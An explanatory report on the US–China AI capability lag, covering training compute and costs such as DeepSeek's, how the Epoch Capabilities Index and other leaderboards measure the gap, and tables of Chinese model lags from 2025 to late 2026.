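# Will US compute scaling reopen a wide AI capability gap with China?

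## What the question is and why it arose

Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. The research group Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many tests. On that index, every model at the frontier (the highest capability available anywhere at a given date) since 2023 has come from the United States, but Chinese models trailed by only seven months on average in data that run to about the end of 2025.

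The American lead in AI models is surprisingly short, given that the United States has far more compute, the processing capacity that trains, tests and runs them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American advantage at roughly ten to one, counting all the AI chips in each country. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put it at about seven to one, with US labs six to nine months ahead. If compute makes models better, seven or ten times as much should produce a lead of more than half a year. American compute is also growing fast, and single data centres now draw a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The question is whether the lead will stay short once those sites are producing models.

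Governments and companies both have a stake in the answer. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States must stay ahead because AI will soon be powerful enough for authoritarian states to repress people "at unprecedented scale". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it is not neutral about how the race should go.

Anthropic's models are called Claude. Its main American rivals are OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. Its main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou; Alibaba, the e-commerce group (Qwen); Moonshot (Kimi); Zhipu, now also called Z.ai (GLM); and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok (Seed). Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model and run it. The leading American companies mostly sell access and keep their models private.

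### How developers make a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer feeds it an enormous body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts, which greatly reduces the arithmetic required.

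Training compute is the total amount of that arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is to count six operations per active parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. For V3, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI lists.

A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant or a problem-solver. Post-training turns it into one. Part of this is imitation of good answers, and part is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and an algorithm strengthens whatever worked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an unusually open account of the second. The team took V3's pretrained base and set it problems in mathematics, coding and logic that a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. Each attempt earned a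 reward, mainly for a correct final answer, and the algorithm then compared it with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem, which is one reason reinforcement learning needs a strong base model.

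The model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or more than five million attempts. It also learned to write much more before answering, checking and revising its work. This first version, R1-Zero, produced output that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. So the team alternated imitation with reinforcement learning to train the finished R1, and one imitation round used about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

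### What limits compute

The compute a lab can use for a training run is the number of chips times the speed each achieves in practice times how long the lab is willing to wait. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in under two months. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of chips OpenAI needed for GPT-4 at about 25,000, and cites expert estimates that a training run could take millions of chips by 2030. Waiting longer is a poor substitute for more chips, because a two-year run would produce a model two years out of date.

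Advanced AI chips are scarce because each one needs three things in short supply: a finely etched logic wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory to feed it data fast enough, and a specialised packaging step that joins the two. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that suppliers of all three were heavily oversubscribed in 2026, with some customers offering double the usual price. The shortage is worse in China because of export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to the country. Memory is the worst bottleneck for Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, and Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

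Scaling compute also requires electricity. One Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts, so a million of them would need up to 700 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking.

Training compute is still a poor guide to how good a model is. The table gives some of Epoch AI's training compute estimates beside each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where higher is better.

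| Model | Developer | First announced | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
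| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

R1 scored about the same as Grok 3 with roughly a ninetieth of the training compute. The comparison somewhat favors R1, because the Grok 3 version used did not reason at length before answering. But there are similar differences among US models, too. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. Methods improve every year, so developers get more out of each operation.

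RAND points out that labs spend only a fraction of their compute on training their flagship models, and the rest on experiments and serving customers. Its commentary compares compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still build one excellent product, but it can't build many, try out many designs, or supply the whole market. This helps explain the puzzle, because a tenfold advantage across a whole country does not mean a tenfold advantage in any one training run.

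### DeepSeek's R1 and the six-million-dollar figure

Most people outside the field first encountered this question in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The model was open-weight and free to use in an app, and it reasoned at length before answering, which only a few American models then did. Investors sold technology shares, worried that cheap Chinese systems could threaten Nvidia and the other leaders (CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*). The widely quoted cost was six million dollars. If a start-up could match the best American models for that amount, both the billions going into chips and the export controls looked wasted.

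The figure is genuine, but it is for V3, the base model, and is in effect what somebody would pay to repeat the final training run, already knowing exactly what to do. DeepSeek's researchers treated the chips as rented and multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this excludes "prior research and ablation experiments", the many trial runs in which a team changes one component to see what difference it makes. The figure also excludes salaries.

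People then compared this figure with the entire budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, likens that to saying that DeepSeek spent less on apples than OpenAI spent on food. It is fairer to compare one training run with another. DeepSeek judged V3 comparable to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight times V3's total. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, that run would have cost a little over $40 million. If the estimate is even roughly right, an eightfold saving is impressive, but it is far smaller than the gap between $6 million and several billion dollars.

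The cost of training R1 itself was first published in September 2025, in the *Nature* version of the paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports it as $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* cites outside estimates for the whole V3 project that range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

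People misread DeepSeek's position as well as its costs. It released R1 just before a run of new American models, and according to thezvi, it was very clear within two weeks that the American labs were still ahead. He puts R1 roughly eight months behind. DeepSeek was a fast follower, a developer that reaches a known result more cheaply because someone else has already shown that it works. Many observers overlooked the difference between catching up and leading, and assumed that because China had gone from far behind to close, it would soon be ahead.

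### Two hypotheses

The narrow gap between American and Chinese models over the past two years may be temporary. DeepSeek's R1 arrived when labs had barely begun to scale up reinforcement learning, so a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of it was enough to compete. That stops being enough as the runs grow, and thezvi expected DeepSeek to have increasing trouble with its shortage of compute. Large data centres also take years to plan and build, and labs then need months more to train and test models there, so the American models that Chinese labs matched in 2025 were trained on earlier, smaller clusters. The largest US clusters are only now producing models. RAND took roughly this view in the spring of 2025, when it expected China to match American models that year but called the narrow gap "neither permanent nor strategically decisive". It estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 leading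 Nvidia chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's.

Pressure from Washington has grown since. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the US government and American labs were jointly clamping down on methods Chinese developers had long relied on.

People who expect US compute scaling to reopen a wide gap have been waiting a while, which is awkward for their hypothesis. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, eighteen months after R1, thezvi judged the gap in months to be the smallest yet. Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that the very large clusters are still to come, which is true for now, but they can't give that reply indefinitely.

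The rival hypothesis is that followers stay a fairly steady distance behind the leader, however much the leader spends. The leader bears the expense of approaches that fail. Once a method works, others learn of it from papers, departing staff or the product itself, and the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. Extra spending by the leader therefore advances the frontier but also gives followers more to copy. Kimi K3 fits this hypothesis well, since a preliminary result put it exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* adds that Chinese researchers are talented, and that any attempt to keep China from advanced AI will probably prove "ephemeral". However, its forecast that China will get there within "a handful of years" is looser than the hypothesis, because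 it would allow a very wide gap in the meantime.

K3 also shows that followers need compute. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open model at the time. thezvi credits much of its gain to this increase in size, which he thinks Moonshot will not be able to repeat for a while. So the two camps largely agree that compute matters, but disagree about whether Chinese labs will have the resources to keep copying frontier models as the original training runs get bigger.

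### What counts as a wide gap

Testing either hypothesis requires a threshold. The measure here is the backward-looking lag, the number of months since the US frontier reached the capability that the best Chinese model has now. In early November 2025, for example, the best Chinese scores on the ECI were just above 145. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in mid-April, so the lag was a little under seven months.

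A wide gap means a backward-looking lag of more than 12 months that lasts for at least a year. The 12-month threshold is based on Epoch AI's data, in which the lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023 and averaged 7. The threshold is well above that average, but the lag has exceeded it before, so the word "reopen" is fair.

The second number is needed because the lag grows by a day every day that no better Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly when one does. A Chinese lab that delays a release by a few months could push the lag past 12 months even if nothing fundamental had changed. Only a gap that lasts through several rounds of releases on both sides would suggest that compute is holding Chinese labs back. The standard is deliberately demanding. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine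 months, which would be longer than the average since 2023 but still not a wide gap.

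## How the gap is measured, and why the answers differ

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and within days people had placed it anywhere from level with the best American models to most of a year behind them. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited its first place in a ranking of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). On the ECI, it was about five months behind. Neither result is wrong, because measuring the lag requires an analyst to choose tests, reduce the results to a score and convert that score into time, and there are several defensible ways to do each.

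### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks quickly become too easy for the best models. Once those models all score close to 100%, the test can't be used to rank them, and older models all score near zero on a test hard enough to replace it. Comparing models across several years therefore requires linking tests that few models have in common.

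Epoch AI does this with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI likens it to chess, where players have ratings and puzzles can have them too. Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 is 5.4 points short, so the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.43), or 39%, on WeirdML. The same model should score 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The steeper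 benchmark is better at separating models close to its difficulty but worse at ranking the rest, because their scores cluster near 0% or 100%.

Epoch AI estimates all these numbers at once from an incomplete table of scores, since not every model has a score on every benchmark. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, B's scores link A to C even though A and C have no benchmark in common. The fit rates a benchmark as difficult if otherwise strong models do badly on it, and rates a model as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and counts 264 models with scores. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise of the index over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

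The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For every other model, the fit produces a range of plausible values, and Epoch AI publishes the average of that range along with a 90% credible interval, the Bayesian version of a confidence interval. In data from September 1, 2026, K3 scores 157.3, with an interval from 154.7 to 159.7. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best American model available when K3 came out, scores 162.5, so the capability gap was about five points. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model could complete with a 50% success rate.

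The biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who set out the original method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, concede that it can't, but defend the simplification because its results look sensible. They found that some Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Similarly, a Chinese model that was level with the frontier in coding and a year behind in mathematics would get one ECI score, somewhere in between. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four.

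### Fixed weights and human votes

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index. It averages scores on a small set of benchmarks, giving each a fixed weight. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the weights used when K3 came out: 34% for agentic tasks (long jobs that a model works through step by step, using software tools), 24% for coding, 24% for scientific reasoning and 18% for general tests. K3 scored 57, behind only Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

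The analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, objects that this method ignores how hard each benchmark is, and that agentic and coding tasks make up 58% of the total. scaling01 would call the index a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability. That seems right, though most customers are paying for everyday usefulness, and an American company could lose business to Moonshot even if it led on the ECI.

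The index also can't go above 100, so a leader near the top gains fewer points than a follower for the same improvement. This can make the follower seem to be catching up when it isn't. scaling01 tested for this by stretching the scale to undo the compression. Moonshot and Zhipu still had faster peak rates of improvement than the American labs, so the ceiling doesn't explain their progress on this index.

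Arena, a public website, relies on human judgment. A visitor types in a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to those of chess players, in which the difference between two models predicts how often one will beat the other:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used these ratings to put the American lead at 2.7%. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, and the difference of 39 is 2.7% of 1,464. But this percentage is meaningless because the ratings, like temperatures in Celsius, have an arbitrary zero point. Arena could add 1,000 to every rating without changing any prediction, and the lead would fall to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the lead would be 8.4%.

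Under the formula, a 39-point difference means the American model should win about 56% of the comparisons. That is a small edge in what visitors to the site prefer. Many everyday requests are easy enough that both models handle them well, so people choose on style. A large difference in ability on harder work could easily fail to show up in the votes.

How K3 compares with American models depends heavily on the test. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports Arena ratings in front-end coding of 1,679 for K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5, which means K3 should win about 57% of their head-to-head comparisons. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 got about 39%, while some American models got close to 90%. Of the two results, only the FrontierMath one counts towards K3's ECI score, because Epoch AI's formula needs scores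 between 0 and 1.

### From scores to months

Converting a score difference into a lag requires the release dates of earlier models. An earlier American model is unlikely to have exactly the Chinese model's score, so the simplest way to measure the backward-looking lag is to find the record-setting American models that scored just above and just below it, and count the time since each was released. The UK AI Security Institute does something similar with its own cybersecurity tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the institute matched recent open-weight models to closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

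scaling01 applied the bracketing method to K3 right after its announcement, before Epoch AI had published a score. From the few results then available, scaling01 calculated a preliminary, unofficial ECI of 155.5. This put K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on February 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5. K3 followed the first by 161 days and the second by 133, so the lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months.

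Epoch AI later gave K3 a score of 157.3, nearly two points higher, but K3 still falls between GPT-5.3 Codex, now at 156.2, and GPT-5.4 Pro, now at 158.6. On the preliminary figures, K3 was barely above GPT-5.3 Codex, and drawing a straight line between the two American models gave a lag of 5.3 months. The same calculation with Epoch AI's scores gives 4.9 months.

The alternative is to fit a line through each country's record-setting models and measure the distance between the lines in months. scaling01 prefers this method and got 6.1 months. It reduces the influence of lucky release dates, but if K3 was the start of a faster Chinese trend, a line fitted mostly to older Chinese models would be slow to reflect it. A compromise is to compare K3's own score with the American line. Epoch AI's American line, which rises by 14 points a year, reached K3's score of 157.3 around February 10, about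 5.1 months before K3's release.

The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long a Chinese lab will need to match today's best American model. It equals the backward-looking lag only if both sides are improving at the same rate. Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead and gains 14 points a year, while the follower gains 10. The leader was at the follower's present level about 5 months ago (6 ÷ 14 of a year). The follower will need about 7 months (6 ÷ 10 of a year) to reach the leader's present level.

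For the forward-looking figure, scaling01 chose Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 and made available to selected partners. The Chinese trend line reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 on March 7, 2027, 11 months after that announcement and just under 8 months after K3's release. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the ECI, which includes unpublished benchmarks, and hugobowne notes in *Epoch AI* that those scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The 161 is therefore a conversion and rather uncertain, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166.

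| Measurement of Kimi K3 | Index | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Between adjacent American models | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| K3's later score against the American trend line | ECI | 5.1 |
| Chinese trend line against American trend line | ECI | 6.1 |
| Between adjacent American models | Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Chinese trend line against American trend line | Artificial Analysis | 2.9 |
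| Forward to Mythos Preview, from its announcement | ECI (estimated) | 11 (8.7 to 14.4) |

The choice of index matters more than the choice between a bracket and a trend line. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 came between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old. If the trends on that index continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones during 2027, whereas on the ECI trends they would never catch up.

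One technical advantage of the bracket is that it depends only on the order of the models. Stretching or squeezing the scale still leaves K3 between the same two models. A straight trend line also assumes that a one-point gain at 130 represents as much improvement as one at 155, which is much harder to establish than the order.

### What pushes the answer up or down

The developer has the most freedom to choose flattering tests. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and that none tested serious mathematics or handling very long texts. Epoch AI limits this problem by running many tests itself and collecting others from independent leaderboards, but it can't stop developers from training towards well-known benchmarks. It cites some evidence that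 the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates the Chinese lag. thezvi also thinks K3 is better at benchmarks than at practical work.

The measured gap also depends on how much reasoning each model is allowed to do. Most current models can spend more or less time reasoning, and for each benchmark Epoch AI uses a model's best score at any setting. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it ignores the cost. scaling01 argues that K3 reasons less efficiently than its American rivals and so is further behind than its score implies. Artificial Analysis's testing costs don't support this, since it paid $0.94 per task for K3 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But prices depend on profit margins as well as efficiency, so the comparison doesn't settle much.

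The measured lag also depends on whether expensive versions of American models are counted. OpenAI's Pro models use extra compute on each answer, and one of them, GPT-5.4 Pro, was the first American model to beat K3's score, in March. Without the Pro models, the first would be the standard GPT-5.5, from April 23, and the lag would be only 2.8 months.

Dates are another source of error, because labs have their models before the public does. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the announcement. scaling01 suggests that American labs test for safety more thoroughly before release, which might add a month to the true lag. The difference can be much larger. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. The lag of almost seven months in early November 2025 is measured from the release, and would be ten and a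 half months if measured from the announcement. That figure is probably too high, since the o3 that OpenAI released was not quite the model it had first shown, but the example shows how much mixing announcement and release dates can distort an estimate.

Even with perfect dates, the scores are imprecise. With the American scores held fixed, the low end of K3's credible interval, 154.7, would put it behind a model released in December 2025, a lag of 7.1 months. The high end, 159.7, would put it ahead of every American model released before late April, a lag of 2.8 months. A difference of a month or two between published estimates is therefore small relative to the uncertainty in the scores. But the whole range is far below the 12-month threshold.

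Finally, a model's score can change even if nobody tests it again, because Epoch AI refits the entire index as new results come in. This has already altered the measured lag for November 2025. Epoch AI treats two models as equal if they are within one point of each other. In its data from the end of 2025, the best Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, were more than a point below o3. By September 2026, Kimi K2 Thinking's score had risen from 145.1 to 146.1 and o3's only from 146.8 to 147.1, which brought them just within the margin. The lag is then counted from the next American record, o3-pro in June 2025, and falls from almost seven months to less than five.

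Artificial Analysis changes its index more abruptly, by replacing the tests. After it introduced harder ones in September 2026, Fable 5's score fell to 50 from 60 in July, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell to 47 from 59, although the models had not got worse. Comparing K3's July score with Fable 5's September score would make the Chinese model appear seven points ahead.

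## How far Chinese models trailed on broad indexes, 2025 to 2026

Epoch AI keeps revising its scores, so the table uses a single version, dated September 1, 2026, for all thirteen Chinese models. The data cover 2023 to mid-August 2026. "Months behind" is the time from the release of the first American model with a higher score to the release of the Chinese model. This is the low end of the range used above for Kimi K3, so it favors the Chinese labs. "Points behind" is the difference in score between the Chinese model and the best American model available when the Chinese model was released.

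| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First US model to score higher | Months behind | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 | April 28, 2025 | 139.6 | o1 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May update) | May 28, 2025 | 142.0 | o1 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Kimi K2 | July 12, 2025 | 140.6 | o1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 25, 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
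| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7, 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24, 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 19, 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 | 10.5 |
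| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | 5.2 |

Differences of about a point on Epoch AI's index don't mean much. In the data from the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and GPT-5.2 scored 152. By September 2026 their order had reversed, with GPT-5.2 at 153.3 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 144.6 to 146.5 over the same period.

### From R1 to the end of 2025

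When R1 became famous in January 2025, it was slightly behind the American frontier on this index, despite the talk of parity. It scored three points less than o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, and their 90% intervals don't overlap (137.3 to 140.8 for R1, 140.9 to 143.7 for o1).

R1 trailed American models by very little time. When R1 was released, o1 was only five weeks old. The next American model down, o1-mini, was a little over four months old and scored three points less than R1, which put R1 about halfway between the two. Thezvi's estimate of an eight-month lag therefore looks too long. However, the problems DeepSeek used to train R1 resemble those in many benchmarks, so the index may somewhat overstate R1's ability.

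Chinese labs then took another six months to beat o1. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored the same as R1 in April, and DeepSeek's May update of R1 scored less than a point below o1. In July, Kimi K2 scored lower than that update, but it answers without reasoning at length first, and it beat GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of that kind, by three points. Meanwhile, o3 had raised the top American score to 147.

Alibaba passed o1 on July 25 with a version of Qwen3 that reasoned at length. It scored 144.8, slightly above the March version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and within three points of the best American model, closer than R1 had come. The release got far less attention than R1's. GPT-5 came out two weeks later with a score of 150, widening the gap to over five points again.

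Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2 then raised the Chinese record, but neither quite reached o3. The lag reached 9.4 months in late January 2026, the longest in the period the table covers, because o3 was that old and still ahead of every Chinese model. However, V3.2 scored 146.5 and o3 147.1, and Epoch AI treats scores within a point of each other as equal. Under that rule, V3.2 had matched o3, and the lag peaked at 7.6 months.

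Epoch AI's average lag of seven months, and its range of 4 to 14 months, cover 2023 to the end of 2025. The 14-month figure very probably reflects the time it took a Chinese model to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. On the September 2026 scores, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within a point of GPT-4 15 months after that release, and Qwen2.5-72B beat it after 18 months. The lag was therefore above 12 months from March to September 2024. Those six months are about half the time a gap must last to count as wide in this report, so no gap since the start of 2023 has met the definition.

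### The sawtooth

The table gives each lag on release day, when a Chinese model looks its best. After that it grows daily until some Chinese lab beats the American model that has been setting the mark, so a graph of it looks like the edge of a saw. Only six of the thirteen releases in the table shortened the lag:

| Release | Lag the day before (months) | Lag on release day (months) |
|---|---|---|
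| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 | 4.4 |

The lag averaged about four months when measured only on those release days, and seven when measured only on the days before them. Averaged over every day from R1's release to K3's, it was 5.6 months. That is a bit lower than Epoch AI's seven, but it covers a different period and uses the generous counting rule.

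When OpenAI or Anthropic sets a record, the backward-looking lag doesn't jump, because the date on which an American model first beat the best Chinese one hasn't changed. The record does widen the gap in points, and it increases how much a Chinese lab must do to shorten the lag later. Because the lag can't rise suddenly, even a huge American advance can take months to show up in it.

thezvi thinks this timing explains some of the excitement about R1, which arrived at the peak of DeepSeek's release cycle and the low point of its American rivals'. Kimi K3 had similar luck with its own side's cycle, though not with the other's. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new flagships in the previous six weeks.

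### The first half of 2026

The leading Chinese company kept changing. Moonshot had the best Chinese model in January, Alibaba at the end of March, Zhipu a week later, Moonshot again in April with Kimi K2.6, Alibaba in May and Moonshot in July. The national lag was therefore shorter and steadier than any one company's, because a delay at one lab mattered less when three or four others were about to release a model.

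DeepSeek, the Chinese company best known abroad, was not among the leaders. Its V4 Pro scored 149.2 on April 24, below the 151.0 that Kimi K2.6 had reached four days earlier. It was also 12.5 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which had been released the day before and scored 161.7. That deficit is the largest in the table. V4 Pro lagged by 8.5 months, close to the US government testing center's estimate of eight months, as reported by Axios. That estimate was for DeepSeek rather than for China as a whole, which was five months behind that week as measured by K2.6.

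GLM-5.2, from June, is a milder example of the same pattern. thezvi calls it by far Zhipu's strongest model and considers both it and K3 impressive. But it scored 152.0 on the ECI, a point and a half below Qwen3.7-Max, so it did not shorten China's lag.

### Had China caught up in July?

Axios wrote after Kimi K3's release that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap to "weeks". Both articles appeared within four days of the release, before many people could use K3.

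In addition to its front-end coding result, K3 placed above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's ranking for general text, at a price 40% lower. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June, which is why Axios could write that China had caught up with the American frontier of a few weeks earlier. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 rated 1,543 on a private test of office work with thousands of input files, second only to Fable 5 at 1,574. However, K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

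The ECI supports part of this. K3 scored 157.3, effectively tying the 157.7 of Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old. The mistake was to treat Opus 4.8 as the frontier, because GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.7 in April, a month before Opus 4.8 came out. On the day Moonshot announced K3, seven American models in Epoch AI's data had higher scores, the earliest from March. Moonshot itself acknowledged in its launch post that Kimi K3's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

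The replies that thezvi collected put K3 behind by varying amounts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI policy, answered the Axios headline with "No it didn't", but granted that K3 was impressive. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about using AI, thought K3 was roughly on the existing curve. He complained that people were drawing conclusions from nearly saturated benchmarks rather than very hard problems. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had recently joined OpenAI, found K3 about equal in coding sessions to the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which implies a lag of 3.5 to 6.5 months.

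Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the longest estimate, about eight months. He looked at how well K3 does mathematics without writing out any reasoning, which gives some idea of how good the pretrained model is before reinforcement learning. On that test, K3 was halfway between two Claude models from May and November 2025. thezvi agrees that K3's post-training was closer to the frontier than its pretraining. If they are right, K3 was weaker in the stage where compute has traditionally mattered most, which fits the hypothesis that American clusters will widen the leaders' advantage. But the evidence is one indirect test of one model.

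Those estimates range from three and a half to eight months, and the ECI figure of four and a half to five months falls within that range. Since every estimate is above zero, Axios was wrong when it claimed that the lead had vanished.

In July 2026 only two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had models ahead of K3, seven in all. Google's best score was 154.6, Meta's 154.3 and xAI's 153.9, so K3's developer, a Beijing start-up, had overtaken three American companies with far more chips. Compute evidently isn't enough to put a lab at the frontier, although these scores don't show whether a lab can lead without it.

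### The American releases of the autumn

Axios had warned that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 might restore some of the US lead. Opus 5 came out eight days after K3 and scored 161.6, slightly less than Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored higher, at 169. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that it scored 174. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, alongside it at the top of the index.

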